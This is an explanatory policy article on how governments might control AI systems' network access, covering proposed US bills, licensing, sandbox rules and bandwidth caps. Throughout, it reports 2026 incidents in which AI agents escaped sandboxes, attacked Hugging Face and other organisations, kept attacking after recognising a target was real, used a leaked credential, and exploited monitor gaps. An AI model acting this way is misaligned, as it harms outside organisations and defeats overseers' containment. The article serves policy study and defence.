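# Government control of AI systems' outside communications and network access: how proposed regimes would work

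## What counts as an AI system's outside communication, and why do governments want power over it?

An AI system communicates with the outside whenever data passes between it and computers or people beyond the environment its operator has set for it. The term *external connection* covers any path the data takes, such as a web browser, chat window, email account or shared file store. Governments, chiefly those of the United States and the United Kingdom, have begun to propose powers over these connections. Some proposals would require developers to get permission before releasing a model or connecting it to a network. Others would require isolation during development and testing, set rules for software that acts on other people's systems, put transfers of the technology under state review, or let an official order a system cut off in an emergency. Most concern *frontier models*, the most capable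 models at a given time, which laws usually identify by training compute, cost or the developer's revenue.

### How a text generator reaches a network

A language model takes in text and produces text. It consists of a large file of learned numbers, the *model weights*, and the arithmetic that applies them, and it cannot open a network connection by itself. Ordinary software, often called a harness, connects it to the outside by giving it a task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a browser. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, such as a command to run or a web address to fetch, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Over a few hundred rounds, the model in effect operates a computer. A model that uses tools in this way to act over many steps is an *AI agent*.

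Developers usually train and test agents in a *sandbox*, the common software form of a *restricted environment*, which limits external connections by design. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that execute the actions a model's output calls for. According to a technical report published alongside it, OpenAI's engineers gave the agent a usable computer, with a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer, and controlled the network boundary separately from that computer, a separation that matters for any law on AI network access.

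Whether an AI system is connected depends on the installation, not the model. The same weights can run without outside access in one data centre while browsing the web in another, so a statute that forbids "a model" to connect has to specify which running copy it means, and on which machines. An environment with no internet link of its own may still reach an internal service that has one, and traffic can then leave through that service. Engineers call traffic that leaves an environment for an outside network *egress*. An *air gap*, the absence of any network link, would prevent this, but sandboxes commonly rely on something weaker, such as an *allowlist*, which blocks all traffic except to listed destinations.

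### The breaches of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It tested them without the safeguards included in customers' versions so that the results would show their full ability. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but their sandboxes shared access to an internal store of software packages, which had a limited internet connection. From 8 July, agents used previously unknown flaws in this service to reach the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data.

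Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Most of the agents' activity stopped on 12 and 13 July as their runs ended, and METR could not determine why so many had ended at once. OpenAI did not begin stopping the evaluation runs until 19 July.

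The two accounts differ on motive. OpenAI says a primary driver was cheating by looking up solutions online. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents could already produce the "flag", the piece of data that proves a successful break-in, but their recorded reasoning shows that they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved any score. Many of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the set, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. In both accounts, no person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so anyone applying a rule based on the developer's intent would have found no intent to attack.

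METR's inquiry was only partly independent. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information. METR left much of the reading to AI agents, which it said were often unreliable. The inquiry did not cover the earlier breaches during training, and OpenAI's own account is the main evidence for those breaches and for how the warnings were handled.

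According to that account, an internal OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had broken the package service, security staff blocked one known route and later rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. The leaders handling that response did not know what the message board was or what it meant. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said that it had reported it to law enforcement. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face knew by then that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but not whose. An alert reached OpenAI's staff on 19 July. The next day, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, they realised that OpenAI's own agents were responsible, and the company said so publicly on 21 July. OpenAI estimates that the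 monitoring it now uses, which scans the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate afterwards, knowing what to look for.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review its records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that six of the runs, forming three incidents, had ended in unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. No agent had to bypass a barrier in these incidents. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, had left the connection open.

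Three models were involved. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company whose name matched the fictional target's and extracted credentials and several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, its reasoning at some point identified the system as real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour, and the package ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned some 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped once its reasoning concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic classes all this as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. That fits the open connection reasonably well but fits the four Opus runs less well, since false instructions cannot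 explain an attack that continued after the model had worked out that they were false.

### The September incident and the pause

OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and monitoring over the summer, and paused some training while it did so. On 20 September another of its agents reached the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), a Press Trust of India story, quotes the company's report at length. The agent was training on a search task and was supposed to see only a stored, offline copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tested its network access and found a gap in the filtering. It sent a few trial questions to a public chatbot and, after getting an answer, sent 18 more.

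The incident seems to have harmed nobody outside OpenAI, but it exposed a flaw in the company's *safety case*, the written argument that a system is safe enough to run. The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not halt automatically as OpenAI had expected, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models.

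OpenAI resumed training frontier models on 1 October, after a pause of 11 days by the company's count. Before resuming, it had teams of agents attack its own sandboxes. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, though not by any route that an agent could trivially use while hiding from the monitors. OpenAI says that it fixed the weaknesses they found. The Straits Times's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, adds that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It also reports that METR and Redwood found further weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors.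 OpenAI said that it had patched the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

### The case for a public power, and the doubts

These episodes support a fairly plain argument for government power over AI systems' outside communication. The harm fell on organisations that had no part in the tests, some of which did not know that anything had happened. Two leading developers each wrongly believed that a system was offline, so a developer's assurance that a system is offline is weak evidence. OpenAI alone decided when to pause, what would count as fixed and when to start again.

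There are also serious arguments against tighter control. Developers run such tests without safeguards because they need to know what a model can do before anyone else has it, and a rule that made the tests too hard to run would leave both companies and governments knowing less. Monitoring also takes computing power, and OpenAI puts the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. The strongest objection is that control could discourage disclosure. Nearly everything known about these incidents comes from companies that published it or let outsiders in, and METR admits that the fear of discouraging such openness influenced its judgement in drafting and editing. A regulator that punished every disclosed breach might soon hear of fewer. That is a reason to design the power carefully, but a weak reason to rely on disclosure alone, given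 how late the disclosures came.

### Four flows that a law could regulate

All the breaches described so far began in testing or training, but a ban on internet access during development would address only one of the four flows.

**Traffic out of a training or test environment** is one kind of outside communication, and the September search agent is a clear example. Under a rule that forbade live connections during training, the agent's first successful question to the chatbot would have been a breach, even if it caused no harm. The rule would stop applying when the developer released the model, because customers buy agents for their ability to connect to outside systems.

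**A deployed agent's actions on third parties' systems.** Here the connection is lawful and wanted, and the problem is what the agent does with it. In one test, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave agents open internet access without telling them how they might use it. According to OpenAI, its model GPT-5.6 Sol then used an access credential that another laboratory's agent had left in public view and registered accounts with outside providers. The testers had approved neither action. An egress rule would not have prevented this, because the traffic itself was permitted, and the same applies to an agent working for a paying customer. Such conduct also occurs outside tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model in limited internal use took unwanted actions that the company's earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI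 paused access to the model and later restored it in part.

**Outside users' access to the model.** After the July breach, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its "trusted access" programme so that Hugging Face's staff could use OpenAI's models to improve their security, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Users in this position send questions and receive answers, while the developer keeps the weights and can close the account. Two kinds of permission are relevant at this stage and are easily confused. *Release approval* is government permission to offer a model to outside users. *Connection approval* is permission to connect a system to an outside network or to give it a class of tools.

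**The transfer of weights or know-how.** According to the consultancy Forrester, Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 while responding to the attack. GLM-5.2 has *open weights*, which anyone may download. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 events without letting the stolen credentials leave its premises. The model's developer could not see or stop this use, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and nobody can recall the copies. People can also transfer know-how without sending a file. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, called a *deemed export*, so a conversation between colleagues may qualify.

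A rule written for one of these flows does little to control the others. The model that drove the July attack was a research prototype that had no customers and that OpenAI never meant to release, so neither a law on release approval nor limits on which customers may use a model would have applied to it. An export control on weights leaves foreign users free to query the same model over the internet, unless it also covers remote access. Emergency powers also differ in what they cover. A *disconnection order* would cut a system's external connections but might leave it running, while a *shutdown order* would stop it from running. Neither order, if addressed to a developer, would affect a downloaded copy on someone else's computer.

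### Legal standing in December 2026

Measures in this field differ in force as much as in content, and press reports often blur the difference.

A *bill* binds nobody until it becomes law. In the United States, both chambers of Congress must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or two thirds of each chamber must override a veto. The 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and every bill it has not passed by then lapses. A member of the next Congress may reintroduce the same text, but it will get a new number and must go through committee again. The November 2026 elections decided who can take up the pending bills again. Members who lost their seats can vote only until 3 January, and the new majority in each chamber will control the committees that decide whether a bill gets a hearing.

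An *amendment* is a proposed change to a bill, so it is a step further from becoming law. A chamber must agree to it, and the bill that carries it must then pass. In the United States, sponsors often attach amendments to the annual defence bill because Congress almost always passes one. In the United Kingdom, the House of Commons can remove what the House of Lords has added, and a bill still unfinished at the end of a parliamentary session fails unless Parliament has agreed to carry it over.

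An *executive letter* can bind a company immediately and without a vote if an existing statute or regulation backs it. For example, the US Commerce Department can use an *is-informed letter* to tell a company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The letter takes its force from existing export-control rules. It binds only the company that receives it, and it does not lapse when a Congress ends, though the department may withdraw it. A letter in which an official merely asks a company to hold back a model has no such legal force, even if the company complies.

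A *voluntary accord* depends on its signatories keeping their word. The accord itself sets no penalty for breaking it, although a consumer-protection agency may sometimes take action against a company that deceives the public about its practices.

Only a *law in force* creates general duties, and a given duty may not apply until well after the law enters into force. The European Union's AI Act, for example, entered into force in August 2024, but its obligations take effect in stages over several years. State laws in the United States stay in effect unless a federal statute displaces them or a court strikes them down, so a bill in Congress does not by itself change them.

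## Would a developer need government permission before releasing or connecting a model?

As of December 2026, no general federal law in the United States requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model or connecting one to a network. Several members of Congress want such a law, and the executive branch has set up a voluntary review. The proposals range from halting advanced development to inviting developers to show the government a model early. Most apply at release, when outside users get the model, so they do little about a model that is still being tested, as OpenAI's was when it broke into Hugging Face.

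### A pause, followed by two permissions

The strictest proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI development. Once the pause ended, developers would need permission from a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it about three weeks later. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version, H.R. 10538, went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate version, S. 5493, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

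The pause would cover any system trained with at least 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications), a threshold that the new department's secretary would adjust every year. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. If 10,000 chips each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they would reach 10^25 in about 29 days. The Standard reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (train further for a narrower purpose) a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Read literally, the freeze on modification would also stop a developer from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous flaw, so the pause would need an exception for repairs.

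The pause would have no fixed end date and would last until the department was fully staffed and had established its safety rules. The president, who would appoint the secretary, could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or shorten it by filling them quickly and accepting minimal rules.

Developers would then need two separate permissions. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes an authorisation to develop or distribute a qualifying model, followed by an approval to deploy it. The department would inspect powerful models before release, but Congress would be requiring developers to meet safety requirements that the department had yet to write. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their short summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar promise "clear rules and model review processes" but give no deadline for a decision and don't say what happens if the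 department never answers an application. Where the law forbids deployment without approval, an unanswered application has the same effect as a refusal. A developer could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies decide, which lets judges compel action that an agency has unreasonably delayed, but the lawsuit might easily outlast the model's commercial life.

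Approval would not exempt a system from the permanent ban on superintelligence, so the definition of superintelligence matters more than the licensing procedure. The sponsors have already changed that definition once. Their early summary covers a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Their 23 September release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers a system that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. The later wording makes it harder for a prosecutor to argue that a model already on sale qualifies because it equals people at writing, programming and mathematics. Both versions also ban systems capable of disempowering humanity, and neither specifies a test or defines what counts as a domain.

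The ban would also cover systems that fall short of superintelligence. The Hong Kong news site HK01 reports in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* that the bill would forbid anyone to develop, deploy, possess or fund a system with "precursor" traits. These include evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, improving the design of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better successor. The cyberattack trait is hard to apply because "unauthorised" describes whether the target's owner consented, not what the model can do. A model that can break into a consenting company's servers could use the same skills on a company that hasn't consented. A broad reading would outlaw the models that security firms use for defence, while a narrow one would cover a model only after it had attacked someone.

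The Act's effect on OpenAI's prototype in July would have depended partly on when the pause began. If it had begun before OpenAI trained the model, and the training had passed the threshold, the model would not have existed. If it had begun after training, the Act might still have allowed OpenAI to test the model. The reported terms forbid training, modification and deployment, and running a finished model through a test in the company's own data centre is arguably none of these. After the pause, OpenAI would have needed the authorisation to develop, but it would never have sought the approval to deploy, because it did not intend to release the prototype.

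The sponsors' summary includes no permission specifically for connecting a model to a network. A developer would need approval to connect one only if the department made that a condition of the initial licence. The sponsors want the department to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", which would give it grounds for requiring a developer to test offline. The department could also order a system off the internet, but that is a separate power that applies after the system is connected.

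### Thirty days at the National Security Agency

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, proposes a faster review in his American AI Security Act. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, would have 30 days to complete the review and could extend it once by another 30 days.

The NSA is a sensible choice for judging cyber risk because it employs professional hackers and can run classified tests. It would be less obviously qualified to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. It also has its own interest in the outcome, because it exploits flaws in foreign software and would benefit from early access to a model that finds them, whether or not the model is safe to release.

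A time limit protects the developer only if the law also specifies whether the developer may proceed or must keep waiting when the agency misses it. American drug law has examples of both rules. A company may start a clinical trial of a new drug 30 days after filing its plans unless the Food and Drug Administration puts the trial on hold, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. An understaffed NSA would let models through unexamined under the first rule and hold up models that nobody had found fault with under the second. The start date matters almost as much, because if the 30 days begin only once the agency accepts the file as complete, officials can extend the review indefinitely by asking for more documents.

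Whether a bill of this kind covered models under test would depend on which event triggers the review. A developer releases a frontier model a few times a year and can plan around a wait of 30 or 60 days, but it could not wait that long for every new connection. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation that went wrong in July, and Anthropic's review of its own past tests covered more than 141,000 runs. An agency could not approve each run separately, but it could approve a type of environment or a class of tools in advance.

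### Compulsory testing without a pass mark

An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), would make deployment depend on testing. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in 2025. The Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear laboratories, would operate an evaluation programme. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, nobody could deploy an advanced system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying with the programme's requirements. The programme would include classified evaluations, attacks on the model's safeguards at least as strong as those seen in the real world, and third-party assessments. Developers would receive formal reports on the results.

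Taking part in the programme seems to be the condition for release, and a bad result would not in itself keep a model off the market, so the bill is closer to a mandatory examination than to a licence. The arrangement is also provisional. Under the text on Congress.wiki, the secretary of energy would have 360 days after enactment to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress, and the programme would have to develop options, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seems likely to arise.

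Hawley's bill, S. 2938, sets its threshold at more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the Sanders-Casar bill. According to CongressDocket, a site that summarises legislation, the energy secretary could replace this definition only by a rule that Congress approved. The Sanders-Casar bill would let the secretary responsible for it change the threshold every year. The threshold can then follow the technology more quickly, but an official also has more room to adjust it to cover a disfavoured company or exempt a favoured one.

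Hawley's bill treats a model as deployed when the developer releases it or gives access to it outside the developer's own custody. The agents that attacked Hugging Face during the July evaluation ran on infrastructure that OpenAI controlled, and no outsider had gained access to the model. The evaluation would therefore have fallen outside the bill's ban on deployment, because the definition does not cover a model gaining access to outsiders' computers. The bill's term "adverse AI incident" would have fitted far better, since it covers loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, scheming behaviour and attempts at any of these.

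### Licensed auditors in place of licensed models

The bipartisan House draft moves further from requiring prior approval. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would govern frontier developers mainly through transparency duties and outside audits. It has no bill number because members circulate discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill.

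The draft defines a frontier developer as a company that has begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Those with more than $500 million count as large frontier developers. The computing total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a developer could not stay under the threshold by doing much of its training after the original run. The definition would not cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales yet, however capable its model.

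The draft Act would license auditors rather than developers. These auditors, called *independent verification organizations*, would check whether a developer complied with the Act and whether its risk framework, policies and monitoring were adequate. The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which a developer meets when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

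That is a cost-benefit test, and it might permit large risks. A model with a 5% chance of causing $100 billion in damage has an expected loss of $5 billion, so it would pass if its anticipated benefits came to $10 billion. The test also doesn't account for who gains and who loses. Customers and shareholders may get most of the benefit while the damage falls on a company that never used the model, as it did on Hugging Face.

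The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would analyse the audit reports, evaluate models from the United States and from foreign competitors, and write guidance. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes the Center's guidelines and standards as voluntary. The draft defines the audit as a review of a company's practices as a whole, so it does not resemble an application for a particular model that an agency might approve, refuse or leave unanswered.

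The draft's definition of deployment is unusually explicit about models under test. It defines deploying as making a frontier model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, and it excludes giving a third party the model for development or assessment. This exclusion usefully lets outside evaluators examine a model before customers have it. But it also covers the arrangement behind Anthropic's incidents, in which an outside firm ran the test environment. Anthropic had therefore deployed nothing under Obernolte and Trahan's definition, and neither had OpenAI, whose July agents were running inside the company.

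A "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of a frontier model and failure of its risk-mitigation measures, with no minimum amount of damage and no requirement that the model be on the market. The July breach would probably have qualified as both a loss of control and a failure of those measures if the prototype's training had passed the computing threshold. A "substantial modification" is a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as adding a new feature or releasing its weights, that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Giving a released chatbot a browser or a command line could well be one.

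The draft's definition of "substantial modification" comes closest to covering the connection of a model, but it leads to an assessment rather than a government decision. The definition is also circular, because a change is substantial only if it calls for an assessment, and it is unclear who decides whether one is needed. A developer that thought a new tool was harmless could conclude that adding it was not a substantial modification.

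### The voluntary review and the GPT-5.6 preview

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026. It created a voluntary process for frontier developers to share models with the government before public release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A developer can decline without breaking the law, and one that takes part can release its model even if officials object or never respond. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released and includes measures on national security.

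Trump's order, signed five weeks before the July breach, was the only instrument described here that had any official effect at the time. It made no difference, and could hardly have made one, because a process for sharing models before public release doesn't naturally cover a research prototype that its developer doesn't intend to release.

The government may have gone further in practice than the order does. According to press reports, officials had to approve each customer before it could use the preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The White House denied that it approves releases. Both accounts can be literally true, because officials can decide which customers may use a model without deciding whether the developer may release it.

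If the reports are right, this was the narrowest form of release approval, granted customer by customer, and it depended on the company's cooperation. Without a statute, officials have no legal test to apply and no deadline to meet, and a rejected customer has no appeal. The preview also did not govern what the model could connect to. It controlled who could send questions to GPT-5.6, whereas testers at the UK's AI Security Institute were alarmed by what GPT-5.6 Sol did with the internet access they had given it.

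### What connection approval would have caught

A law could close this gap by requiring approval before a developer connected any frontier model, released or not, to an outside network. This requirement would have helped less with the 2026 incidents than one might expect, because most of those connections were accidental and developers would seek approval only for connections they planned to make.

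Anthropic believed its test environments were offline, and so did OpenAI in September. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, a misconfigured test gave a Meta model internet access, and the model hacked another company. None of the three companies would have applied for permission to connect a model, because none thought it was connecting one.

The July incident is a more mixed case. OpenAI had deliberately linked its sandboxes to the package store that the agents escaped through. An honest application would have listed that store as a path to the outside, and a competent reviewer might have asked what would happen if an agent took control of it. The British test is the clearest case for connection approval, because the testers had chosen to give the agents open internet access. The testers were also a government body, so the government would have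 been reviewing its own application.

A connection rule has to cover connections that a developer doesn't know it has. It must require permission to connect a closed environment, and also evidence that the environment is closed, from someone who has tried to reach outside networks from inside it. Without that evidence, the rule would burden careful developers who declare every connection and miss those who have misunderstood their own networks.

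### The argument over prior approval

Supporters of prior approval cite the companies' own commitments. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors note that Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology became too advanced for them to run safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors argue that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour these promises, so a public authority must hold companies to them. Casar says advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". Sanders argues that a handful of chief executives should not write their own rules when the future of humanity is at stake.

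Some people inside the companies agree. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff, who thinks superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on the outcome. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the present course. Their concern is not evidence that a licensing department would reduce the danger, and Scholz's statement supports the ban on superintelligence, which is a different measure from licensing.

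OpenAI paused over the summer and again in September, so the charge that the companies did nothing is too strong. But OpenAI set the terms of those pauses itself. Prior approval would give such decisions to someone who does not lose money while the model is held back.

Industry-minded critics object first to delay. Daniel Castro, the president of ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower prices for families (ITIF 2026). He was responding to the Sanders-Casar announcement of 3 September, and his objection is much stronger against the ban and the open-ended pause than against a review that must end within 60 days. Supporters of review can add that the companies already hold models back when their own tests go badly. Delay to defensive uses is a harder problem.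 Hugging Face needed a capable model within days of the attack, and a rule that kept new models from defenders for two months would sometimes help attackers. A fast track for security teams would reduce that risk, but somebody would have to decide who counted as a defender, and the reported vetting of GPT-5.6 customers suggests that such decisions involve a lot of discretion.

Vague definitions are a more serious problem for the ban than for the permission requirements. Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that "artificial superintelligence" would need a definition that could survive constitutional scrutiny. The bill attaches prison terms to some violations, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids. A licensing system partly solves this problem because a developer in doubt can ask before acting.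 A computing threshold solves it better because engineers can calculate the figure before training begins. But computing power is only a proxy for danger, so a threshold of 10^25 operations will cover some harmless models and miss a smaller one trained to break into computer systems.

Officials might also use licences for political ends. A cabinet secretary answers to the president, and a company that needs the secretary's approval before every release has reason to avoid offending either of them. Sanders and Casar oppose Trump's approach to AI, but they would be creating this power while he was in office to appoint the first person to hold it. The usual remedies are published criteria, written reasons, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required similar safeguards for film censorship, including a brief fixed period for the censor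 to act and a prompt court ruling. It is unsettled whether releasing a model counts as speech in the same way as showing a film.

But politics can influence these decisions even without legislation. The reported vetting of GPT-5.6 customers took place without a licensing statute, and the Commerce Department's letters to Anthropic show that officials can also address a single company under existing powers. A company under informal pressure has fewer protections than an applicant with a statutory right to an answer. Anyone who fears political abuse therefore has some reason to prefer a narrow written power to an unwritten one, if the statute also limits informal pressure. Otherwise, companies could face both.

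Critics also expect development to move abroad. Landes reports the argument that a pause without a parallel international agreement could let rivals gain ground without reducing the underlying risk. Sanders and Casar reply that their bill would make it American policy to seek such agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, but no other government is bound to share that aim. There is a better reply, but it applies only to release approval. A rule on deployment in American commerce, such as Hawley's, covers foreign developers too, so a company that moved its training overseas would still have to comply before it sold to American customers. China, the rival that critics usually have in mind, has also required providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms since August 2023.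 Its regulators treat registration as a condition of launch.

Neither reply addresses open weights. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face ran on its own machines in July, came from a Chinese developer, and no American agency had to approve the download. Congress could extend an approval rule to people who download and run such models, much as the Sanders-Casar ban extends to possession. The rule would then apply to every business and hobbyist with enough hardware to run one, and an agency built to review a few developers could not supervise them all.

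## What would a law have to require of a restricted environment?

A law that only required developers to test frontier models in a sandbox would have changed little in 2026, because they already did. OpenAI's agents were running in sandboxes when they broke into Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* on its own July tests says that no agent tried to break out of its sandbox. One agent still tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, which it could reach because the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

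The word *sandbox* describes a kind of software but doesn't specify what that software must block. A virtual machine would satisfy the statute whether it had no outside connection or unlimited internet access. An enforceable rule would have to state what may cross the boundary and in which direction, who may change those limits, and what must happen when something crosses without permission.

### What each form of isolation prevents

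Engineers have five main ways to restrict an environment's outside connections, and they often combine several.

| Form | What it prevents | What can still get through | Work it rules out or hampers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap: no network link to the outside | Attacks and leaks over a network | Data that people carry in or out on physical media | Live browsing, serving outside customers, quick software downloads |
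| One-way transfer: hardware that passes data in a single direction | All network traffic in the other direction | Anything travelling in the permitted direction | Any exchange that needs a reply, including ordinary web browsing |
| Filtered proxy: a server that inspects each request and forwards or refuses it | Requests that the filter recognises as forbidden | Harmful requests that resemble permitted ones | Tools whose traffic the proxy cannot read |
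| Allowlist: a list of permitted destinations | Contact with any other destination | Misuse of a listed destination | Open-ended research on sites that nobody can name in advance |
| Bandwidth cap: a limit on data sent per second | Fast copying of large files, such as weights | Short messages, passwords and commands | Moving large datasets, training one model across distant sites |

A statute that required "one-way transfer" without naming the direction would permit links in either direction. An inward link lets a developer send software updates or saved web pages into the environment while nothing leaves. An outward link can carry activity records to a monitoring team without letting anyone send commands in, but it can also carry an agent's commands out.

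A law that required an air gap would also have to define the term, including where the gap must be. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes an air-gapped network for the most sensitive AI work. It is a voluntary first draft from a non-profit task force that consulted security staff at the leading laboratories. Under the draft, no part of the network may connect to an outside network, but encrypted lines may join several data centres and a remote office in a city such as San Francisco, so the air-gapped network could span a continent.

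OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would train its most advanced models offline, two weeks after Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' access to the open internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had told *Fortune* that separating data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. Researchers could avoid much of the relocation by working from a secure office connected to the data centre by encrypted lines, although Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether long-distance lines can be protected against a hostile state. Adler's doubt is also a reason to legislate, since a law would put the same burden on competitors.

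OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes replacing live access with an "offline world", in which agents keep their browsers and coding tools but use saved and indexed copies of web pages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". That is OpenAI's own judgement, but it sells agents that browse the web and so had a commercial reason to keep live access if saved pages were a poor substitute. Smaller developers may find the switch harder because they would have to build or buy a similar collection of pages.

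OpenAI plans to stay offline until its safeguards improve enough to "justify broader internet access", but has not said what improvement would be enough. A company can leave that open because it is restraining only itself, but a statute would need a test for lifting the restriction so that developers would know what evidence to produce.

### The arithmetic of a bandwidth cap

A legislator can calculate part of a bandwidth cap's effect, which is unusual among these measures. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a link that carries 10 megabits a second would take 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. At 1 gigabit a second, it would take 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. A security team might well notice and stop a transfer that lasted nine days, but it could miss one that lasted two hours.

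The same cap gives less protection to a smaller model. A model with ten billion parameters, at one byte each, would cross the 10-megabit link in 2.2 hours. A law should therefore set a minimum time for copying the weights and let engineers calculate the speed limit from it. To make copying the trillion-parameter model take a year, they would have to limit the environment's total outbound traffic to about 250 kilobits a second. That could still carry roughly 5,000 words of plain text a second, which might be enough for a research team but not for a large consumer business.

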